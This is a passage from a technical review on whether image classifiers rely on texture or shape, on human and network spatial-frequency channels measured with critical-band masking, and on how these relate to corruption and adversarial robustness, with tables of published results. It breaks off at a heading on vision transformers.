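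Yıldırım concludes that different kinds of network converge on a code based on phase or sign. However, the swap favours the image that supplies the signs. If the first image produces the values 3, −1, 2, −2 and the second produces 1, 2, −2, 3, combining the first image's sizes with the second's signs gives 3, 1, −2, 2. This result has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the second image and 0 with the first, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Yıldırım proves that the similarity to the image supplying the signs always equals the similarity between the two sets of sizes, which tends to be high because sizes are never negative. The same holds for the amplitudes of swapped photographs.

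Another of Yıldırım's tests avoids this problem by replacing each value's size with an average over many images. ViT-B/16 still classified over 90% of images correctly, so it needs little information about the sizes in a particular image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to near chance, because after a ReLU the sizes contain all the information. Yıldırım relates amplitude to texture and phase to shape, but accepts that the analogy is loose when "phase" means the sign of a hidden value.

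The evidence for vision-language models is less direct. *Same Answer, Different Representations* attributes their failures to misalignment between low and high frequencies. It notes that rotating or rescaling an image can preserve its overall amplitudes while disrupting its phases. But rotation also rotates the amplitude spectrum, which changes the amplitudes at individual frequencies. Attacking only the phases, as Kim and colleagues did with image classifiers, would be a clearer test.

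## Texture and shape cues in object recognition

A photograph of a cat contains at least two cues to its class, the texture of the fur and the cat's outline. According to the texture explanation, networks rely mostly on the texture, whereas people rely mostly on the outline.

### Texture and spatial frequency

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a shelf full of bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette.

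Neither definition mentions frequency. Stripes 28 pixels wide repeat every 56 pixels, or only 4 cycles across a 224-pixel image. A low-pass filter with a cut-off at 10 cycles per image softens the edges of the stripes but leaves the stripes clearly visible. But sharp outlines need high frequencies, and the same filter turns a sharp black-white edge into a fade about 20 pixels wide. A network can therefore rely on shape and on high frequencies at the same time, and blurring an image weakens both texture and shape.

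### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first compared people with four ImageNet networks on 160 ordinary pictures of objects, and both recognised almost all of them. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings. This could mean that the networks depended on texture, or only that they had not been trained on such drawings.

The researchers made more natural-looking images with style transfer, which alters a picture until its layout matches one image and its surface statistics match another. For example, combining a cat with a close-up of elephant skin gives a cat-shaped animal with grey, wrinkled skin. They made 1,280 images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 classes. They excluded from the analysis 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class, leaving 1,200 cue-conflict images.

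Ten participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons, under instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network assigns 200 images to the shape's class, 600 to the texture's class and 400 to other classes, its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600) = 0.25. The score excludes the 400 other answers. A network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,120 others would also score 0.25, although it recognised the shape or texture in only 80 of 1,200 images.

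People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten participants still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also made images by filling silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so its strength depends partly on how researchers make the images.

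### What changes a network's shape bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the source of this texture bias. They first trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues. One set showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so shape and texture differed only in scale. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Convolutional networks can evidently learn shape, so the bias probably comes from how researchers train them on ImageNet.

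Random cropping is one cause of texture bias. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The piece often shows an object's surface without its outline. When a fixed central crop was used instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Colour changes, blurring and added noise together had a larger effect. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above, and the percentages of shape and texture answers are out of all the cue-conflict images.

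| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

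Shape answers more than tripled, so these networks became better at recognising the shapes. Shape bias can also rise without such an improvement. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then retrained only its last part to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on object labels throughout. The score was higher because the network gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%), while its share of shape answers was nearly the same (14.2% against 13.5%).

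The training objective otherwise mattered less than the images. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary training on labels with the same alterations. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

A preference for texture may suit ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds with similar shapes but different coats. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary network with a shape-biased one whose kernels sample pixels farther apart. They retrained only the last layer of each on several small datasets. The shape-biased network was more accurate on sketches (57.6% versus 54.5%) but far less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% versus 71.5%).

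### Networks that see only small patches

BagNets, introduced by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, show how well a network can classify ImageNet images from local detail alone. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that examines patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide and combines the evidence from them, ignoring how the patches are arranged. Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a version in which style transfer replaces each photograph's texture with the style of a random painting. They tested each network on the dataset it was trained on. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-ranked answers.

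| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ordinary photographs, but a network needs more of the picture when texture is uninformative. Like the results on filtered images from Yin and colleagues, this shows that a cue is available, but not whether a network with access to the whole picture relies on it.

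A 33-pixel patch may contain small shapes, such as an eye or the tip of a beak, as well as texture. The local content that BagNets separate from global content therefore includes both texture and local shape.

### Shape information that the output does not use

A network may encode more shape information than its classifications reflect. Hermann and colleagues froze two texture-biased networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal features to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Guessing would give 6.25%. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, so the last stages of these networks discard some shape information.

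Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a layer's units encode each cue. They made pairs of pictures that share only a shape (one photograph in two styles) or only a texture (two different objects in one style). If a unit's values for the two pictures are strongly correlated across many pairs that share a shape, the unit probably encodes shape. For a correlation ρ, and assuming normally distributed values, the two values share at least this much information:

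−½ · log(1 − ρ²)

The bound is 0 when ρ is 0 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. They turned correlations into numbers of units by adding up the correlations for each cue and converting the totals into shares of the layer.

| Network | Shape units (of 2,048) | Texture units (of 2,048) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

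The order is as expected, but the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches cannot follow an object's outline, yet the method assigns it 276 shape units, about four-fifths as many as the ordinary ResNet-50. Much of what the method counts as shape must therefore be local.

Stylised training changed the estimates mainly in the last two of ResNet-50's five stages. In the final stage, 26.2% of units were shape units, compared with 17.0% after ordinary training. In the first stage, the share was 12.5% in both networks.

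In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues froze each network and trained three small layers to draw the object's silhouette from the network's final features. They scored each drawing by its overlap with the true silhouette. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8%, close to the 82.2% of a network trained end to end for this task and far above the 58.0% of one with random weights.

However, a network may encode a good deal about an object's shape without using much of it to classify the object. When layers added to the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had only to pick out the object's silhouette in stylised pictures, their output overlapped the correct silhouette by 60.3%. When they also had to name the class at each pixel, the overlap dropped to 26.4%. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the figures were 45.7% and 8.5%.

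### The challenge of Burgert and colleagues

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the usual reading of the cue-conflict test. They have three objections to its design:

- **Mixed cues.** Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with the texture. An image with a "chair texture", for instance, can contain recognisable parts of chairs.
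- **Unequal area.** The texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up local evidence over the whole image, so the texture's class gets a stronger signal.
- **Icons as answers.** Participants chose between icons that showed silhouettes, which may have led them to match shapes when they were unsure.

They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network can prefer texture without relying on it. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then picks the class with the most points. In a cue conflict, the texture's class always wins by 3 to 2, so the network's shape bias is 0. But if researchers remove the texture from ordinary photographs, the correct class still wins by 2 to 0, so accuracy doesn't fall.

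Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 classes. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

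Twenty participants each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 written class names or a "not clear" button. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, but the second was trained with a modern recipe that used longer training and stronger image alterations.

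| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter removed much of the texture, but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than the texture filter did in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included zebras, stone walls and spiders' webs, for which the network depended unusually little on local shape.

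The result also depends on the type of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when the filter weakened texture, and many networks trained on medical images depended strongly on colour.

### Whether shuffling removes only shape

By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

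These measurements also have problems. One of the two texture measures is the share of energy at high frequencies, which would miss coarse stripes and include sharp outlines. The shape measures compare edges at the same position before and after the shuffle, so they count a contour that has moved as lost, even if it is intact inside its piece. A claw or an eye smaller than 37 pixels can survive whole, but the shuffle reliably destroys the arrangement of parts at scales larger than a piece, including the pattern of any texture too coarse to fit inside one.

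Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew only the borders of the shuffled pieces onto unshuffled photographs. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Network and grid | Borders only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| Standard ResNet-50, 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| Modern ResNet-50, 4 by 4 | 87% | 84% |
| Modern ResNet-50, 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |

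They point out that the full shuffle did more damage than the borders, so the false edges cannot account for all of it. But the borders alone account for about half of the standard network's loss on the 8-by-8 grid, and for most of the modern network's loss on both grids. Borders also interrupt real contours, so some of this damage may come from lost shape.

The choice of photographs and the scoring matter less. The researchers mostly picked photographs on which a ResNet-50 was very confident, and these may contain several strong cues, so losing one does little harm. They also counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct class a probability above 50%. Under the usual rule, which takes the most probable class, the standard network's result for local shape rises from 28% to 36%, still far below its result for texture (84%).

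The best support for the older test comes from Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They also remove one cue at a time, so their images contain no conflict between classes, but they get nearly the opposite result. To remove texture, they let colours spread along edges but hardly across them, over 16,384 small steps. To remove shape, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a randomly chosen part of the same picture. A ResNet-101 correctly classified 98.9% of the original pictures, 32.6% of those without texture and 84.8% of those without shape.

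The cells average 1,568 pixels in area, close to the 1,394 of a piece in the 6-by-6 grid, so piece size cannot explain why one network kept most of its accuracy and the other lost most of it. The networks and the scoring rules differ. The irregular cells may introduce false edges that are less disruptive than those of a regular grid, and random filling can copy an informative part of the object several times. The stronger removal of texture probably explains much of the other half of the disagreement.

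Across 43 networks, Heinert and colleagues' measure of shape bias correlates strongly with the older cue-conflict score. This suggests that the cue-conflict test ranks networks sensibly, even if its images are flawed. But the new measure divides each accuracy by its average over all the networks, so the correlation doesn't establish that any particular network relies mostly on texture. For example, a large ConvNeXt counts as shape-biased although it was more accurate on the texture images (96.9%) than on the shape images (83.8%).

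Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. When 88 people identified either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people often cannot recognise the texture, their shape answers are weak evidence that they would ignore a texture they could recognise. Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert's method doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

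Their replacement shows one cue at a time. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. It scores each cue separately by how highly a network ranks the correct class, so a loss of texture recognition is not mistaken for a gain in shape recognition. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified an average of 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes, compared with 21% and 4% in the cue-conflict images when they could choose any ImageNet class.

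The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of either main paper. Standard ImageNet networks tend to follow texture when style transfer makes texture and shape conflict, but they also depend heavily on how local parts fit together. *The Shape of Events* (2026) makes the same distinction by describing its higher cue-conflict scores as a shift in preference and using shuffled pieces as a complementary test.

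### Stylised training and common corruptions

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a shape-biased network is more robust. Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Without further training, this network classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% after standard training. They trained a third network on both datasets, and a fourth on both datasets and then further on ordinary photographs. The table gives the networks' corruption errors on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

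| Training images | Average of 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Lowered contrast | Defocus blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 56.6 |
| Stylised | 77.3 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 88.8 | 79.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
| Both, then ordinary | 73.8 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Training on both stylised images and unaltered photographs reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions. The researchers attribute this to a shape-based representation, since noise and weather disturb local textures more than outlines. But the network trained on stylised images alone was no better on average than the standard one, partly because it made more errors on unaltered photographs.

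The network's poor result on blurred images also shows why shape and low frequency are different. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. The same training can therefore make a network both more shape-biased and more sensitive to the loss of high frequencies.

Stylised training makes texture uninformative and also gives the network a much more varied set of pictures. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects with edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of a photograph's contours. Edge maps contain shape and almost no texture, but they add no variety of style.

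They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the first trained initially on the images named in the table, and then ordinary photographs were added for further training. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The answers are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from those answers with the usual formula.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
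|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on any of the four kinds of stylised image raised that accuracy. Stylised edge maps blended with the original photographs gave the highest accuracy, although they keep the natural texture and produced the fewest shape answers of the four.

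Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it varies the appearance of images that otherwise stay close to natural photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They rank the networks by their number of shape answers. By the usual formula for shape bias, the network trained on stylised photographs ranks highest, rather than one of those trained on edge maps. Their conclusion still holds under that formula, since the edge-map network has a high shape bias (75%) but the lowest accuracy, and training on the blended images gives the highest accuracy with a lower shape bias (63%). Taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

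Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already have features that withstand corruption. They kept all the standard network's convolution weights fixed and used blurred pictures to adjust only the scale and offset of its normalisation layers. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The experiment tests what the network contains. It is not a practical defence, because it requires knowing the corruption in advance. The result resembles the finding that hidden layers hold more shape information than the output uses.

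### Shape bias and adversarial perturbations

None of these experiments on stylised images and edge maps included an adversarial attack, and a network that is robust to corruptions may still be vulnerable to attacks. Heinert and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adversarial training tends to increase shape bias, but this does not establish whether increasing shape bias by other means would protect a network.

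An attacker can alter contours as well as texture. If the brightness on the two sides of an outline differs by less than 16/255, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can erase the outline by brightening the darker side and darkening the brighter one. With the same budget, the attacker can draw a false edge of 16/255 across a uniform surface. A network that ignored texture completely could still be vulnerable if its answer depended on faint contours.

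## The frequency bands people and networks use to recognise objects

Comparing texture with shape doesn't show which spatial frequencies people and networks need to recognise an object. Vision scientists study this in people with the contrast sensitivity function, which describes the frequencies people can see at all, and critical-band masking, which finds the frequencies they use for a particular task. Researchers have recently applied both to neural networks.

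### The contrast sensitivity function

A grating is a pattern of stripes that vary smoothly between light and dark. Its contrast is the difference between its highest and lowest brightness divided by their sum. The contrast sensitivity function gives, for each spatial frequency, 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can see the grating. For example, someone who can just see a grating at a contrast of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200 at that frequency.

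Human sensitivity peaks at around 2 to 4 cycles per degree, according to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It falls at higher frequencies because the eye's optics blur fine detail, and at lower frequencies because neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit each other, which makes gradual changes in lighting less noticeable.

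The sensitivity peak's position in cycles per image depends on viewing distance. If a picture is 3 degrees wide, a peak at 3 cycles per degree is at 9 cycles per image. At half the distance, the picture is about 6 degrees wide and the peak is at 18 cycles per image.

The function applies only to barely visible patterns. Well above the threshold, gratings of equal contrast look about equally strong at every frequency. Researchers need a different method to find out which visible details people use to recognise objects.

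### Critical-band masking with letters

Harvey Fletcher developed critical-band masking in 1940 to study hearing. Noise makes a tone harder to hear if their frequencies are close, but has little effect if they are far apart. A researcher can vary the noise to map the band of frequencies a listener uses to detect the tone.

In *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied this method to vision by adding visual noise to letters. They found that people identify letters with the same filter, or "channel", that they use to detect gratings.

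This was unexpected because letters contain useful information at many frequencies. An ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the image, also used lower frequencies that people neglected. The narrow channel therefore seems to come from human vision rather than from the letters. Oruc and Landy also note, in their slides on *Letter identification*, that every frequency band contains information that distinguishes letters.

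Majaj and colleagues (2002) found that people kept using the same frequency channel even when noise masked it and left other frequencies clear. But later work by Oruç and Landy, described in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions* (Young and Smithson, 2014), suggests that people can switch channels when the noise is strong enough. The channel may therefore be partly a preference rather than a fixed limit.

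The channel's position depends on the size of the letters. Majaj and colleagues related it to stroke frequency, the average number of lines that a horizontal slice through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width in degrees:

f_channel / 10 = (f_stroke / 10)^(2/3)

Here f_channel is in cycles per degree. For the letters that Young and Smithson used, with 1.57 strokes per degree, the formula gives 2.91 cycles per degree. Making a letter eight times as large divides its stroke frequency by eight but the channel frequency by only four, so the channel frequency doubles when measured in cycles per letter. People thus use finer detail, relative to letter size, to identify larger letters. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports this pattern for several fonts and for Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees.

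Estimates of the channel's width vary. Young and Smithson take it to be one octave, and Majaj and colleagues measured 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002) give Solomon and Pelli's result as about two octaves in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*.

### Masking objects in photographs

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used the method to compare 14 people with 76 networks on 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, bottles and trucks.

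The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would rarely push pixels beyond black or white. They then added noise in one of seven octave-wide bands centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, and some pictures had no noise. Participants had unlimited time to choose a category.

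For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy dropped to 50%. They converted this threshold to a sensitivity score from 4, for a threshold of 0.02, down to 1, for 0.16. The score was 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

S(x) = A · exp( −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) )

Here x numbers the bands from 0 to 6, A is the curve's height, μ its centre and σ its spread. Since neighbouring bands are one octave apart, σ is in octaves. The curve falls to half its height at a distance of σ√(ln 4) from the centre, so its full width is

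bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ

For people, σ was about 0.42, which gives a bandwidth of 1.0 octave. The centre was at 1.75 × 2^4.5, or 39.6 cycles per image, so the human channel extended from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. Networks could therefore fail on high- or low-frequency noise that hardly affected people.

The widest estimates of channel width are partly extrapolated. A six-octave channel centred on the same frequency as the human channel would extend to about 320 cycles per image, but a 224-pixel image contains no frequencies above 158 cycles per image, even diagonally.

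The fixed 50% threshold could also make weaker networks look more broadly tuned. A network that classifies 55% of the noiseless pictures correctly reaches the threshold after losing five percentage points, which slight noise in almost any band might cause, while a network that starts at 90% has to lose 40. The researchers excluded 12 networks that scored below 50% without noise. They also tried setting the threshold relative to each network's noiseless accuracy, and the channels of the networks they checked changed little, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and networks.

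### How narrow the human channel is

The human channel width of exactly one octave is less precise than it looks. According to the published parameters, the fitted curve has a height of about 2 at the 28-cycle and 56-cycle bands and almost 0 at the other five. Its peak of 4 lies between those two bands, where the researchers did not measure. A curve with a peak of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and stay within 0.1 of zero at the other bands.

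Other analyses of the same 14 people's data give wider channels. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) fitted a different model in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* and defined the channel's edges as the frequencies where people tolerate twice as much noise power as at the centre.

| Analysis of the 14 participants | Width in octaves | Centre in cycles per image |
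|---|---|---|
| 2023, one curve fitted to the averaged data | 1.0 | 39.6 |
| 2023, average of the individual fits | 1.4 | 39.1 |
| 2026, new model | 1.5 | about 14 to 19 |

The lower centre matters more than the extra width. A 1.5-octave channel centred at 19 cycles per image extends from about 11 to 32, so it barely overlaps the original band of 28 to 56. A network trained to use the original band might therefore not be using the frequencies people use.

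The channel also depends on the picture and its size. In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024) found that removing the backgrounds increased the channel's median width from 1 to about 1.5 octaves. They suggest that people separate an object from its background partly by frequency.

In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) showed seven people photographs for 200 milliseconds at widths of 3, 6 and 12 degrees. The channel was again about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre followed the same two-thirds power law as for letters. By that law, enlarging a picture from 3 to 12 degrees raises the centre by about 59% in cycles per image. Participants in the 2023 experiment worked online, probably with different screens and viewing distances, so the position of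 their average channel is approximate.

Brain recordings suggest that the narrow band originates early in visual processing. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues scanned ten people as they looked at photographs with and without noise. The range of noise frequencies that produced a response widened from two octaves in the first visual area of the cortex to five in a later area involved in recognising objects. But the range that stopped a classifier from identifying the picture from brain activity stayed at about two octaves.

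The researchers conclude that the first area sets the width of the channel and that later areas make recognition more tolerant of noise. The classifier had to distinguish only ten pictures, one from each category, so it didn't have to recognise new examples of an object.

### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

Among the 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and adding centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. People fit this trend, with the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias. The networks also differ in training data, size and design, so the correlation doesn't show that a narrower channel causes shape bias.

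To measure adversarial robustness, Subramanian and colleagues attacked each network with 32 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. Across all the networks, bandwidth did not significantly predict robust accuracy. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance, but networks with wider channels were more robust. These networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budget, which suggests that adversarial training itself widened the channel and made it less like the human one.

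Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless propose that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. They note that people have narrow channels and withstand adversarial attacks, and that among networks without adversarial training, narrower channels were associated with somewhat higher robust accuracy. But most of those networks had very low robust accuracy, so there was little variation to explain. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal directly and found that training networks towards the 28-to-56-cycle band did not improve robustness and could reduce it.

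The link between wide channels and robustness is also uncertain, because it disappeared when Subramanian and colleagues repeated the attack with 20 steps and the more usual budget of 4/255. They suggest that even weak adversarial training enabled networks to withstand this smaller attack, so the networks' scores hardly differed. That would be surprising, because a perturbation of 4/255 can have an l2 length of 6.1, while the networks' training budgets ranged from 0 to 5.

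The number of networks behind the correlation is also unclear. According to the main text, the network trained with a budget of 1 has the widest channel, but an appendix lists it, along with those trained at 3 and 5, among the networks excluded for low accuracy. In any case, a wide channel means only that noise in many bands can disrupt a network. The network could still rely mostly on low frequencies.

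### Blurred images and human-like errors

Another way to compare people with networks is to check whether they misclassify the same images. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Max Wolff and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

p_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, which for accuracies a₁ and a₂ is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If both are right 75% of the time, p_exp is 62.5%. Agreement on 73% of images then gives a κ of 0.28, and agreement on 76.4% gives 0.37.

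The human answers came from an existing benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted photographs, sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern. Wolff and colleagues tested a large version of CLIP on the same images, both filtered and unfiltered, without retraining it.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
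|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, unfiltered images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Researchers had adapted Imagen, an image-generating model, to classify images. Earlier work suggested that its human-like errors might come from learning to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank CLIP's images to the same size and then enlarged them again, CLIP's error consistency with humans rose above Imagen's. Shrinking alone can therefore produce such an advantage, but they did not test Imagen at a higher resolution. That test would show more directly whether shrinking explains Imagen's result.

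Some of CLIP's gain in error consistency could come from its lower accuracy. A model that makes almost no errors cannot share many with people, and the blur lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level. But high-pass filters also reduced accuracy and led to low error consistency, so lower accuracy alone is not enough to produce the gain. Wolff and colleagues also trained a filter to maximise error consistency, and it kept mostly low frequencies. Error consistency reached 0.38 with this filter, though they trained and tested it on the same images.

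The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, it halves the amplitude of waves at about 17 cycles per image, leaves 15% at 28 cycles and almost nothing at 56. It removes most of the human channel as measured in 2023 but leaves most of the lower band from the 2026 analysis. Viewing time may also matter, since participants in the 2023 experiment could look for as long as they liked.

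Wolff and colleagues explain the benefit of blurring with the contrast sensitivity function. When an image appears only briefly, human sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies, and the function for a 200-millisecond presentation resembles their best blur. Using the function itself as a filter gave an error consistency of 0.365. However, they judged the resemblance with a formula that gives low frequencies much more weight, so differences at high frequencies barely affect the result. They did not test longer viewing times, when people make fewer errors and move their eyes around the image.

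Their explanation also draws on earlier reports that networks already have the contrast sensitivity of people with unlimited viewing time. Results from Cai and colleagues cast doubt on those reports. They measured how much the internal features of 45 models, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, changed when a pattern appeared on a plain background. No model they plotted followed the human curve for barely visible gratings, and CLIP's response varied irregularly with frequency.

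CLIP and DINOv2 were much closer to people on contrast masking, in which one pattern makes a similar one harder to see. They also partly matched people's tendency to see strong contrasts as equal across frequencies. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on plain backgrounds, so models get little chance to learn human-like detection thresholds.

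Neither comparison included adversarial perturbations, and a model that makes human-like errors on distorted photographs could still be easy to attack. An attacker who knows about the blur can use the frequencies it preserves. For example, a 2.5-pixel blur keeps about 60% of the amplitude at 14 cycles, and Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack still succeeded every time with its cut-off at that frequency.

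## Frequency explanations for the robustness of vision transformers

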